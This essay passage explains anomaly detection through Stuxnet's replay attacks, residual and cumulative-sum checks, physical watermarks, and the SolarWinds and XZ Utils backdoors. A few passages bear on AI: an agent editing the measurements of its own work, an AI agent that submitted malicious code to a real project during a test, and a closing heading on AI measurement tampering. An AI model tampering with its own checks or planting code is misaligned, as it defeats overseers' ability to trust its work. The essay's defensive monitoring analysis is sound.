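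Language models can still raise many false alarms. *HIDBench* (2026) tested them on finding intrusions in records from two attack exercises run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. All the models did substantially worse on the later exercise, in which several attacks overlapped. On the Windows 10 records from that exercise, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged up to 1.4% of harmless events, or about 14,000 per million. Gemini 2.5 Flash is a small Google model from 2025, so current models may do better. The drop between the exercises also supports the old complaint about test data, since a detector's score on one set of records was a poor guide to its score on the other.

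Language models may help most with the semantic gap, because they can look up background information and explain why an event is suspicious. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) cites Sommer and Paxson's closed-world objection and Axelsson's base-rate argument as reasons to move to such detectors. Their explanations still have to be correct, and the HIDBench results show that a model can misjudge thousands of harmless events.

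Reviews published in 2026 describe much the same obstacles as in 2010. *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) warns that changes in harmless behaviour can cause false alarms, and lists data set quality and the constraints of real deployment among the continuing difficulties. According to *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026), security teams still depend heavily on explicit detection rules, which analysts can understand and adjust to their own site.

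## Stuxnet and the checking of industrial sensors against physics

A mail program could make its system calls in almost any order, so a monitor has to learn the normal sequences from past records. In an industrial plant, a monitor can also use physics to check whether sensor readings are consistent with the commands the equipment received. If a valve lets water into a tank and nothing drains it, the level must rise, even if nobody has ever opened that valve before.

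This check is most useful when someone may have tampered with the readings. The best-known example is Stuxnet, malware designed to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant.

### Two attacks on the same centrifuges

Enrichment centrifuges spin uranium hexafluoride gas very fast to separate the lighter uranium from the heavier. At Natanz they were arranged in groups of 164, called cascades, and small industrial computers called controllers ran their valves and motors. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011), an analysis for the security company Symantec, describes Stuxnet's goal as reprogramming such controllers and hiding the changes from the operators.

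Symantec later found an older version, which *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues) dates to November 2007 or earlier. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs how it worked. The malware first recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings. It then closed the valves that let gas out of the cascade while more gas flowed in, so the pressure rose. During the attack, it played the recording in a loop to the control-room screens and any alarm software. The plant's own control program kept running on the false readings, but its commands no longer had any effect.

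The malware monitored the centrifuges closely and stopped before it destroyed them. Langner infers that the attackers wanted rotors to wear out early, so that the breakages would look like the engineers' own failure. Destroying hundreds of centrifuges at once would have led the Iranians to the cause.

A second version, from 2009, raised the rotors' speed from the normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes. About a month later it slowed the rotors to 120 revolutions per minute and brought them back up, which took 50 minutes. Rotors vibrate when they pass through certain critical speeds, and each pass can break them.

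This second attack, on rotor speed, suspended the normal control program. Any display of rotor speed took its number from the controller's memory, which nothing was updating, so it would have kept showing the last normal value. Rotor speed hardly changes in normal operation, so a constant number on the screen had a likelihood ratio close to 1. Many accounts say that this attack also replayed recorded readings, which Langner, whose team found the replay code in 2010, calls the most common technical mistake about Stuxnet.

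### How the malware came to light

Pressure and speed played no part in the discovery of Stuxnet. Zetter (2011) reported that on 17 June 2010 Sergey Ulasen, an antivirus specialist at VirusBlokAda in Belarus, read about a customer's computer in Iran that kept restarting. In Langner's words, the company "practically stumbled over" the malware. The *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010) dates the start of Symantec's own investigation to 13 July.

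The 2009 version was more conspicuous to antivirus researchers because it spread by itself and used previously unknown flaws in Windows and stolen digital certificates. The older version looked much like an ordinary project file for Siemens controllers. Somebody submitted a sample to VirusTotal, a shared malware-scanning service, in 2007, but no antivirus company understood it at the time. Langner thinks researchers might never have recognised it if the later version had not still contained its code.

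Natanz's engineers could have noticed several incongruities without any antivirus software. Langner points out that, without their ear protection, staff could have heard a whole cascade slow almost to a stop and speed up again. If the plant monitored its rotors with the Siemens software that Stuxnet could infect, that software would also have requested unexpected data from the controllers every five seconds. Langner's laboratory found this traffic within hours. The 21-second loop was also suspicious, because noise from a real pressure sensor does not repeat exactly. Checking for exact repetition is in the spirit of R. V. Jones's advice to examine a signal's variance as well as its average. The check would fail, however, if the display rounded the readings so coarsely that they seldom changed anyway.

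Broken centrifuges were another sign. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) estimated in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than they had expected even for this unreliable design. But centrifuges had been breaking at Natanz from the start. The control screens marked failed ones with grey dots, and Iran let press photographers take pictures of the screens. Because ordinary failures were so common, extra failures were weak evidence of sabotage. Langner cautions that even now nobody can be sure how much of the damage Stuxnet caused.

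### Predicting the next reading

To check readings against physics, engineers need a dynamics model. The standard linear version has two equations:

x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k)

y(k) = C x(k) + v(k)

Here x(k) is the true state of the plant at step k, u(k) is the command sent to the equipment and y(k) is the sensor reading. The matrices A and B describe how the present state and the command determine the next state, and C describes what the sensors measure. Random disturbances are w(k), and sensor noise is v(k). The monitor estimates the state and uses that estimate to predict the next reading. The residual r(k) is the difference between the actual reading and the prediction.

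For a water tank, the model follows from the fact that water does not appear or vanish:

next level = present level + (inflow − outflow) ÷ area of the base

Suppose the tank's base measures 2 square metres, the inlet valve is open and delivers one litre a second, and the outlet pump is off. The level should rise by half a millimetre a second, or 30 mm in a minute. If the sensor reports a rise of 12 mm, the residual is −18 mm. The tank may be leaking, the valve may be stuck or someone may be falsifying the reading. The residual reveals a problem but does not identify which of these caused it.

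Small residuals are normal because of noise, so the monitor needs a rule for deciding when they are too large. The simplest rule looks at each residual separately and raises an alarm when one is above a fixed limit. It misses a small error that persists. The *cumulative-sum* rule, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + |r(k)| − b)

The total *S* starts at zero. At each step the monitor adds the size of the residual and subtracts an allowance *b* for normal noise, but never lets *S* fall below zero. When *S* exceeds a threshold, the monitor raises an alarm and resets *S* to zero.

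With *b* = 0.5 and a threshold of 5, a steady residual of 0.7 adds 0.2 to the total at each step. The total is exactly 5 after 25 steps and 5.2 after 26, which exceeds the threshold and sets off the alarm.

| Size of every residual | Change in S at each step | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | none, S stays at 0 | never |
| 0.7 | +0.2 | step 26 |
| 1 | +0.5 | step 11 |
| 3 | +2.5 | step 3 |

A rule with a limit of 2 on each separate reading would catch only the last of these.

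The allowance must exceed the average size of a normal residual, or the total would climb even when nothing was wrong. If normal residuals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, their average size is about 0.4, so an allowance of 0.5 leaves a small margin. A larger allowance produces fewer false alarms but ignores larger errors.

### Recorded readings and the watermark

Recorded readings can pass this test because they came from a real plant and are therefore consistent with physics. When a plant runs steadily, its current commands are much the same as those during the recording, so the old readings fit them too.

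A mismatch when the recording starts might reveal the replay, but it usually fades because the monitor corrects its estimate of the state with every reading and soon follows the recording instead of the plant. *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, by Liu, Mo and Johansson, shows that the mismatch fades if the matrix (A + BL)(I − KC) is stable, which means that repeated multiplication by it shrinks any starting error to zero. Here L is the matrix that turns the estimated state into a command, K is the matrix that sets how strongly each reading corrects the estimate, and I is the identity matrix. When the mismatch fades, the detection rate falls to the false-alarm rate, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the matrix is unstable, the mismatch grows and the monitor almost surely detects the replay. *DynaMark* (2025) finds the same weakness in machine-tool controllers, where the residuals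 during a replay were statistically indistinguishable from normal ones.

In 2009 Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a remedy that engineers now call a *physical watermark*. The controller adds a small random amount to each command, known to the monitor but not to an outsider. Live readings respond to the latest variations, but a recording contains only responses to old ones, so the residuals grow. The watermark is an active probe, like the American message about Midway's water supply. CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*, an abstract of their work, compares a replay to intruders playing old security video while they break in. A watermark is then like a guard who switches the lights on and off at random times and checks that the picture changes.

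The watermark costs something every day, whether or not anybody attacks, because the commands are no longer the best ones for running the plant. Engineers often measure control performance by an average cost *J*, which combines squared deviations from the target with squared control effort. In Liu and colleagues' survey, the increase is

ΔJ = tr[(V + BᵀSB)Q]

where Q is the covariance matrix of the watermark, which describes how strong it is, V is the price put on control effort, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. S here is a matrix from the controller's design that prices future deviations, and has nothing to do with the cumulative sum. With one command and one measured quantity, the formula is just (V + B²S) × Q. Doubling the variance of the watermark doubles the extra cost. It also doubles the expected rise in the squared residuals during a replay.

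The table shows the trade-off for a hypothetical controller that holds one quantity at its target. Each unit of command moves the quantity by one unit, and the disturbances and sensor noise both have a variance of 1. The control cost is the squared deviation plus the squared command, which averages 2.24 per step without a watermark. The table scales squared residuals so that their normal average is 1. The last column gives the number of readings after which the expected average during a replay is three standard errors above normal.

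| Variance of the watermark | Extra control cost | Average squared residual during a replay | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12% | 1.08 | about 3,000 |
| 0.5 | 59% | 1.39 | about 120 |
| 1 | 117% | 1.78 | about 30 |

At one reading a second, the weakest watermark takes about 50 minutes to reveal a replay and the strongest about half a minute. An operator who fears sudden damage may accept the drawbacks of a stronger watermark, but for slow wear of the kind Langner describes, 50 minutes might be soon enough. These figures are for a test that averages the squared residuals. Liu and colleagues also describe a better test that uses the exact watermark values to calculate how the readings should differ during a replay.

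Engineers have looked for watermarks that interfere less with control. Liu and colleagues describe a scheme that scrambles each sensor's output at the source and restores it at the controller, which leaves the commands unchanged and so does not reduce control performance. Other schemes add the watermark only some of the time. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends the tradeoff between detection and control performance to plants that linear equations describe poorly, but only in simulation.

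A watermark can also work when the sensor is a camera and the dynamics model is a neural network. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (2026) replaced live camera images with old ones in 30 test runs. With a watermark, the monitor detected the replay in 29 of them, after a median of 1.23 seconds, but without one it detected none.

### The most harm an attack can do without an alarm

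Most studies evaluate a detector by counting how many test attacks it catches. In 2016, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues argued in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* that this count is misleading when attackers know the detector and can adjust to stay below its alarm threshold, because the detection rate is then zero by definition. They proposed measuring how far an attack can push the plant in a given time without raising an alarm. A detector is better if it allows less deviation for the same average time between false alarms.

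By this measure, the cumulative sum is useful even when it never raises an alarm. If S never exceeds its threshold, the sizes of the residuals over *n* steps add up to at most the threshold plus *n* × *b*. With a threshold of 5 and an allowance of 0.5, that is 55 over 100 steps, whereas a rule that only limits each residual to 2 allows 200. Most of the earlier work that Urbina and colleagues reviewed tested each residual separately.

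They ran their experiments on a room-sized water treatment plant in Singapore. In one stage, a pump adds acid to keep the water near pH 7, and water below pH 5 damages filters and pipes. The researchers first tried simple attacks, with both rules set to a false-alarm probability of 1%. Both rules raised an alarm when the researchers falsified the pH reading, but only the cumulative sum did when they kept the pump running and reported it as off.

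A simple linear model looked good enough in these results, but it was weaker than a nonlinear model against attacks designed to stay below the threshold. Such an attack could bring the water below pH 5 in less than three minutes against a linear model, even a more elaborate one, but took more than five minutes against the best nonlinear model. The acid changes the pH after a delay, and a model that predicts this delay poorly has large residuals even in normal operation, which gives an attacker more room to stay below the threshold.

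Another stage has a tank that should stop filling at 0.8 m and overflows at 1.1 m. The researchers made 20 undetected attacks, averaging 40 minutes each, in which the reported level rose more slowly than the real one. Rules that judged each reading separately prevented an overflow only when their limits were so tight that they caused many false alarms. The cumulative sum prevented an overflow while raising one false alarm every 170 minutes on average.

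Urbina and colleagues call this tolerable. One tank would produce about eight false alarms a day, and a plant with 100 such monitors would have more than 800. The estimate comes from eight hours of normal operation, which would contain only about three false alarms, so the true interval could be much shorter or longer. Urbina and colleagues prefer the time between alarms to a percentage because an operator can understand it immediately. A rate of 0.1% could mean one false alarm a day or one every few minutes, depending on how often the detector makes a decision.

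For more realistic data, the researchers recorded over 200 gigabytes of traffic at a US water utility with more than 100 controllers. They could not attack the utility, so they calculated how much false data a detector would have let through. They found 4,310 pairs of signals with highly significant correlations. Using a closely related signal to help predict another reduced the deviation an undetected attack could cause, as long as the attacker controlled only one of the two.

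How much harm an attack can do also depends on how the plant is controlled. In a simulation of a power grid, the researchers interfered with the equipment that keeps the frequency at 60 hertz (Hz) but left the frequency readings genuine. A controller that responds only to the present error left the grid off target. A controller that also adds up past errors and corrects for them brought the frequency back to 60 Hz, but the temporary deviation could still be large, and a sudden change of more than 0.5 Hz can damage generators. The second controller had no such long-term advantage against false sensor readings, because it was correcting an error that did not exist.

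### Physical laws and learned habits

The power-grid simulation also compared a model that used only past frequency readings, much as a habit-based baseline would, with a state-space model that also used the commands sent to the equipment. An undetected attack could push the frequency roughly ten times as far from 60 Hz with the first model as with the second. Past readings alone cannot reveal that the equipment has stopped responding properly to commands.

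A check based on a physical law is also harder to mislead through gradual changes than the British radar operators were in 1942. Somebody who slowly falsifies a tank's level readings can shift a moving average, but can't change the tank's area or how much a litre of water should raise the level. The law also covers harmless events that have never happened before. For example, the equation predicts a tank's first complete refill as well as any other.

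The coefficients in a plant's equations still have to be measured. Pumps wear and sensors drift, so even a good model's coefficients slowly become wrong. For most processes nobody writes down the full equations, so the monitor learns its dynamics model from normal operation and can have the same weaknesses as any other learned baseline.

In *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026), Shi, Xiang and colleagues measured how serious these weaknesses are by comparing five detectors on records from three testbeds. The SWaT testbed purifies five gallons of water a minute in six stages, according to *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026). WADI is a water distribution network with 127 channels of sensor and equipment data, and HAI combines water treatment with a boiler, a steam turbine and simulated power generation. Four of the detectors learn patterns with neural networks, and the fifth, GeCo, derives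 models of the process from normal records.

Shi and colleagues set each alarm threshold to flag 1% of the normal training data. During later normal operation at SWaT, the four neural detectors flagged 78% to 80% of the time, while GeCo flagged 1.3%. The plant's normal behaviour had changed enough to make four of the five baselines useless for raising alarms, although the study does not identify the physical cause.

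Shi and colleagues tried continually updating the baseline with a 12-hour moving window, pausing the updates while alarms were frequent. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen moment during an attack has larger residuals, relative to their usual variation, than a randomly chosen normal moment. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | SWaT, fixed baseline | SWaT, updated | WADI, fixed baseline | WADI, updated |
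|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| FuSAGNet | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| TranAD | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| NSIBF | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| GeCo | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

Updating the baselines improved three detectors' results on WADI, where their fixed baselines no longer fitted. On SWaT, updating reduced GeCo's performance from the best fixed-baseline result to close to chance. A long attack can become part of an updated baseline, and the pauses did not always prevent this. GeCo's fixed-baseline result on SWaT supports modelling the process, but its fixed baseline did worse than NSIBF's on WADI, so the advantage is not general.

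*Digital Twin Degradation* (Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas, 2026) uses a detector closer to the procedure described above. It predicts the plant's state one, three, five and ten steps ahead, scores how unusual the pattern of residuals is, and feeds the scores into a cumulative sum. On SWaT, it reached up to 98% detection reliability with false-alarm rates below 2%, even when some of its data arrived late or not at all. If the 2% is a share of time, that could still mean nearly half an hour of false alarms a day.

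*SRLR* (2025) compared attack detectors on the frequency control of a power grid. EncDec-AD, a neural network, caught 67% of the attack data, but only 23% of what it flagged was part of an attack. NSIBF caught 85%, and 67% of what it flagged was part of an attack. The best results were close to 99% on both measures.

The share of alarms that are real on a testbed is a poor guide to the share at a working plant, because attacks are far more common on testbeds. In SWaT's test data, about 12% of the readings come from attacks. If a detector flagged 90% of attack readings and 1% of normal ones, 93% of its alarms on that data would be real. At a plant under attack for one hour a year, only about 1% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

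### When the attacker also controls the sensors

All these tests compare commands with readings, so they depend on at least some of the data being genuine. Urbina and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who controls all the sensors and equipment can make the readings match the predictions while the plant moves into a dangerous state. The residuals then contain only ordinary noise. Every observation is as likely under attack as in normal operation (a likelihood ratio of 1), so neither a longer record nor a lower threshold helps to tell the two apart.

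In practice, an attacker may not know the plant well enough to hide an attack completely. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) analyses attackers who alter both the commands and the readings. Any error in their model of the plant leaves part of the attack's effect visible in the residuals. If the error is small, noise can hide that effect, and the cumulative-sum rule often failed to detect it. PASAD, a detector that looks for changes in the structure of a signal, did consistently better under realistic noise.

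Watermarks have a similar limit. They reveal a recording because it cannot respond to new commands, but Liu and colleagues report that the original schemes fail against an adversary who also knows the plant's physics. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues describe another kind of active detection, in which the defender keeps changing the system's dynamics. This makes knowledge of the plant's past responses less useful to an attacker, but the defender must update the monitor's model after every change.

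A more basic remedy is to add an observation that the attacker cannot alter. In the tank, a separately wired float switch can show that the water is too high even if every reading on the plant's network is false. At Natanz, the sound of the rotors was such an observation, because it did not pass through the infected controllers. A company that monitors an AI agent also needs evidence that the agent cannot alter, because an agent that can edit the measurements of its own work can make them match any prediction.

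## SolarWinds and XZ Utils: two software backdoors found through small irregularities

An attacker who falsifies every reading on a plant's network still can't stop the rotors from making noise. Malicious software also has side effects, because it uses a computer's processor and usually contacts other machines. Such side effects exposed two *backdoors*, hidden code that lets its makers into other people's computers. One arrived in updates to a commercial product from SolarWinds and was discovered in December 2020. The other was in XZ Utils, a free data-compression package, and was discovered in March 2024.

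### Traffic that looked like telemetry

SolarWinds, a Texas company, makes Orion, a program for managing computer networks. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Cybersecurity* (2022) says that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021) describes a dry run in which the attackers added test code to Orion. From February 2020 they hid a backdoor in Orion's updates, and nearly 18,000 customers received a compromised update.

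The attackers went further into only a few of these networks. *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies* (Fox, 2021) reported White House figures of nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, or 0.6% of the customers who received the update. The other networks would have shown much less suspicious activity. According to WIRED, the attackers had been in their victims' networks for four to nine months when the campaign was discovered.

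FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) describes how the backdoor disguised its traffic as that of the Orion Improvement Program, which sends usage data, or *telemetry*, from the product to SolarWinds. The attackers had altered the software before SolarWinds signed it, so the infected file also carried the company's genuine digital signature, which shows who issued a file but not whether its contents are safe.

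An administrator who saw Orion sending what looked like telemetry had no more reason to object than Snowden's colleagues did when he moved documents. The mismatch was in the destination, since Orion's telemetry should go to SolarWinds and this traffic went to servers the attackers controlled. A monitor with a list of SolarWinds' addresses could have flagged it without a baseline of past traffic.

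### FireEye's alert about a second phone

The security company FireEye found the backdoor after the same attackers broke into its own network. Its chief executive described the discovery to Congress in Mandia (2021), *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*. In late November 2020, an alert showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes. Such registrations are common when a popular new phone comes out. FireEye's staff followed up anyway and found that the employee had not registered the phone.

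That check took little effort, and it was effective because the intruder controlled the account but could not change what the employee remembered. Suppose that one such alert in 1,000 comes from an intruder, and that an employee who did register a phone would wrongly deny it one time in 1,000. A denial then has a likelihood ratio of about 1,000, which raises the odds of an intruder from 1:999 to roughly even.

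FireEye knew from the phone that there had been an intrusion, but not how the attackers had got in. More than 100 employees investigated almost around the clock. FireEye announced the breach on 8 December. After exhausting nearly every other lead, the investigators examined a server that ran Orion. They took the whole Orion platform apart and found the hidden code. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published its findings the next day.

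FireEye also suggested signs that other victims could look for, such as one account logging in from two distant places within a short time. If an account logs in from Chicago and then from Dallas 20 minutes later, its owner would have had to travel at almost 4,000 km/h. Like the radar plot of an "aircraft" flying at 25 knots, this speed is implausible whatever is normal for the account. The logins can still be legitimate, because some companies route their employees' connections through another city.

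### Three investigations that missed the backdoor

The US Justice Department noticed a sign of the hack in late May 2020, before FireEye detected it, WIRED reported in 2023. A server with a trial version of Orion was contacting an unfamiliar system on the internet. The department brought in Microsoft and Mandiant, a firm that FireEye owned. The investigators suspected that somebody had broken into that one server, possibly through a flaw in Orion, but SolarWinds' engineers found no flaw when they looked. Contact between the company and the investigators ended in July, and a month later the department bought Orion. Mark Warner, the chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, was therefore only partly right when he said at a hearing in February 2021 that neither the government nor anyone else had detected the hack before FireEye (The Washington Times, 2021).

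Around the same time, the security firm Volexity traced a breach at a think tank to the think tank's Orion server and suspected a backdoor, but could not find one. In September, Palo Alto Networks noticed anomalous activity involving its own Orion server, and it too contacted SolarWinds without success.

The Justice Department's investigators took the anomaly seriously, in an inquiry that lasted about two months and involved three companies, but they settled on the wrong explanation. Schneier (2023), in *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier*, wrote that the department did not realise what it had detected and so ignored it, but "ignored" is too harsh for an inquiry of that size. The attackers had inserted the backdoor while SolarWinds was compiling Orion, the step that turns source code into a program computers can run. If its engineers searched only the source code, they could not have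 found the backdoor.

A break-in on one server was a reasonable explanation for one incident, but less so for three. Suppose that investigators would normally find an average of 0.2 unexplained break-ins on Orion servers in five months, across all of SolarWinds' customers, but an average of 3 if its updates contained a backdoor. If the incidents occur independently at a steady rate, the likelihood ratio for *k* incidents is

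(3 ÷ 0.2)ᵏ × e^−(3 − 0.2), or about 15ᵏ × 0.061

| Incidents known | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a backdoor, starting from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.09% |
| 2 | 14 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 205 | 17% |

With these invented figures, one incident is no evidence of a backdoor in the updates, but three would justify examining Orion's code in detail. SolarWinds heard about at least two of the three. The Justice Department says it told CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, about its incident, but the NSA did not learn of it until January 2021.

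### Two years of ordinary maintenance

The makers of the XZ Utils backdoor spent about 17 months earning the right to publish the software, then waited almost another year before attacking. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) begins in October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a small, harmless improvement, the first of many. The project's maintainer, Lasse Collin, was an unpaid volunteer with little time, and several correspondents, probably fictitious, pressed him to share control. By March 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases.

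In February 2024 Jia Tan added malicious code to the project, hidden in what looked like sample files for testing the software. Compression projects often need such files, and people often make them by hand, so there is no readable source code to review. Another part of the backdoor was in the project's release packages but not in its public source code. On some Linux systems, the backdoor let the attacker use SSH, the standard program for remote login, to run commands without logging in.

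A baseline of Jia Tan's behaviour would not have helped detect the backdoor. After two years of useful work, everyone was used to accepting Jia Tan's changes, and adding test files and publishing releases were a maintainer's normal duties. The new test files were out of place, however. Andres Freund, a developer of the PostgreSQL database, pointed out that none of the project's tests used them when the first infected version came out.

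### From processor use to the backdoor

Freund announced the discovery on a security mailing list on 29 March 2024. His message, Freund (2024), *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, compares two attempts to log in with a username that did not exist. The server took 0.299 seconds to refuse the login before the infected version was installed and 0.807 seconds afterward. The program requesting the login used 0.202 seconds of processor time in both cases, so the extra half second came from the server.

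Freund noticed unusual processor use before he noticed the delay, which is the best-known part of the story. He had been measuring the speed of other software and wanted as little else running on the computer as possible. He saw that the SSH server was using a surprising amount of processor time on login attempts that failed immediately because of wrong usernames. He explained this in *A backdoor in xz* (andresfreund, 2024), correcting a reader of the Linux news site LWN who had assumed that a slow login gave the backdoor away.

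He then profiled the server, measuring which parts of the program used the processor. Much of the processor time went to liblzma, a library from XZ Utils, but the profiler could not match that time to any named function. This made him suspicious, and he remembered an odd warning a few weeks earlier from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. It had appeared in his automated tests of PostgreSQL after a software update. He compared runs with the backdoor active and inactive and found where they diverged. At first he thought somebody had tampered with the copy distributed by Debian, a version of Linux, but the same code was in XZ Utils' own releases.

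Freund expected that refusing an unknown user would take almost no work. His measurements also had very little noise. If login times over the internet vary with a standard deviation of 1 second, it takes 36 logins for an extra half second to reach three standard errors. If the standard deviation is only 0.05 seconds on a quiet machine, a single login delayed by half a second is ten standard deviations above normal.

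Others had seen the memory errors too. Cox's timeline records them in Red Hat's versions of Linux on 4 March, more than three weeks before the discovery. The errors arose because the backdoor was written for a different memory layout. On 8 March Jia Tan published a supposed fix, which Cox calls an effective misdirection. The next day Jia Tan made the real fix by replacing the two test files, saying the new versions would be easier to reproduce.

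Anyone could have tested the false explanation by rebuilding XZ Utils with only the change of 8 March. The errors would presumably have remained. They could also have asked why replacing two sample files stopped memory errors in a program that should never have read those files outside its tests.

The day after Freund's announcement, Mark W. (2024) asked people on Valgrind's mailing list to always investigate the errors the tool reports. That is good advice for a few errors in a program that handles logins, but most memory errors are ordinary mistakes. Users of Gentoo, another version of Linux, had reported crashes in the same release of XZ Utils. The crashes seem to have come from an unintentional bug, since Gentoo's SSH server did not load the infected library. A bug like that in the same release would make the memory errors weaker evidence of a backdoor.

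### Where the disguises ended

Jia Tan's disguise was aimed at code reviewers and relied on a good reputation, plausible explanations and test files that nobody could read. It did not hide the backdoor's effects on processor time and memory use, which a reviewer would not have seen by reading the source code.

SolarWinds fits this pattern less well. The intruders registered a phone as a separate action, not as a side effect of the code in Orion, although the registration did appear in a channel that the imitation telemetry could not cover. The Justice Department's clue came from network traffic, the channel the disguise was designed for. The attackers had copied the form of the traffic, but they could not receive it themselves if they sent it to SolarWinds. A monitor should therefore check details that the attacker cannot change without giving up the purpose of the attack, even in a widely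 monitored channel.

One attentive person is not always enough to uncover a backdoor. In these two cases, people noticed something odd on at least six occasions, and only two of these led to the backdoor. Freund's attention was nearly enough to uncover the one in XZ Utils, though he said that the discovery had required "a lot of coincidences". At FireEye, an automatic alert started the investigation and more than 100 people continued it. The Justice Department, Volexity and Palo Alto Networks had noticed signs of the same campaign without finding the SolarWinds backdoor, although Volexity suspected the right cause. The memory errors seen at Red Hat did not lead to the XZ Utils backdoor either.

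### Backdoors that nobody has found

These two cases are weak evidence for Whaley's congruity theory, which holds that every deception creates the clues needed to expose it, because a backdoor that left no noticeable clue would not be among the known cases. Suppose attackers release 200 backdoors, half with a conspicuous side effect and half with almost none. If defenders find 80% of the first group and 5% of the second, 80 of the 85 backdoors they find will have a conspicuous side effect.

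| Type of backdoor | Released | Found | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous side effect | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Almost no side effect | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| Total | 200 | 85 | 115 |

More than half of all backdoors are still hidden. But 94% of the 85 known ones have a conspicuous side effect, so a historian who studied only those would wrongly conclude that backdoors are nearly always discovered.

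We also can't infer the number of hidden backdoors from the number of known ones. If defenders find a share *p* of all backdoors, two known cases imply about 2 × (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* unknown ones. That is 0.2 if defenders find 90% of backdoors, but 18 if they find 10%. Freund found the XZ Utils backdoor 33 days after its release, but this is weak evidence of how long a typical backdoor lasts, because any average of discovery times leaves out backdoors that nobody has found.

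Researchers can avoid this bias by planting backdoors themselves and counting how many a detector finds. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) did this in *Not In My Git Yard* because luck and manual review had stopped the known attacks on widely used free software. Planted backdoors may still be easier or harder to find than real ones.

### Turning the clues into automatic tests

Freund's timing comparison would be easy to automate. A project could time a failed login on a quiet machine before and after every update and investigate any large change. But useful new features also slow programs down, so somebody would have to find out where the extra time went.

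For SolarWinds, the equivalent check would be to compile Orion again on a separate computer and compare the two results. If the source code and the second computer were clean, only the first result would contain the backdoor. But two clean builds can also differ, for example because each contains the time it was made. Comparing the XZ Utils release package with the public source code poses a similar problem. Besides the extra malicious script, the package contained many harmless files that were not in the source code.

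Pappas and Gazzillo (2026), in *Build Code is Still Code*, test the build more directly. Their prototype, Foreman, records which files each stage of building a program reads and compares them with a list of what that stage should need. Compiling a program, for example, should not require its test data. When they built the infected version of XZ Utils under this rule, Foreman flagged the two files that contained the malicious code. The rule does not depend on knowing how the backdoor works, although Pappas and Gazzillo already knew where to look when they wrote it. Extending it to the earlier stage that configures the build would have produced dozens of false alarms, because that stage legitimately reads test files.

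Language models can compare two compiled versions of a program without the source code. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini a clean and an infected version of the XZ library. Each model summarised the differences, then judged both sets of summaries. GPT-5 classed the changes as malicious from either set of summaries. GPT-5 mini classed them as malicious from GPT-5's summaries but benign from its own. The XZ attack was already famous, so the models may have learned about it in training, which would make this an easier test than an unknown backdoor.

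Kokkonis and colleagues' detector, Lily, returns to the system calls that Forrest and colleagues used in 1996. It runs a new version of a program on a large number of automatically generated inputs for ten minutes and records which kinds of system call each input causes. Lily raises an alarm only if two conditions hold:

- The combination of calls does not occur when the new version runs on a collection of ordinary inputs saved from earlier tests.
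- The old version does not produce the same combination from the same input.

The first condition allows for new features that ordinary inputs already use, and the second excludes odd behaviour that existed before the update. In one infected release of the file-transfer program vsFTPd, logging in with a username containing a smiley let the user control the computer. Lily found an input that did this and narrowed 1,407 changed lines to seven.

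Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily on 13 programs, with 20 runs for each change. In the table, a commit is a single set of changes to the source code, while a release may combine thousands of commits.

| Change tested | Runs that detected a backdoor | Runs on harmless changes that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | 90% | 0.2% |
| Release | 83% | 4.3% |

Every backdoor was found in at least one of its 20 test runs, but XZ Utils was not among the programs tested. For releases of three programs, the detection rate was about 40%, because their older versions had less developed test programs. Most of the false alarms on commits came from four very large merges in the programming language PHP, so a project that often makes such merges should expect a higher false alarm rate.

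Lily examines what the code does, so its results do not depend on the contributor's reputation. It could also test code from an AI agent, such as the one that submitted malicious code to a real project during a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026. Most of its alarms would still be false because backdoors are rare. If one commit in 100,000 contains a backdoor, Lily would raise about 200 false alarms per 100,000 commits, and only about one alarm in 220 would be real. But each report points to fewer than a dozen lines of code, which a maintainer can read far more quickly than FireEye could analyze Orion.

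## Measurement tampering: AI systems whose sensors show a false success

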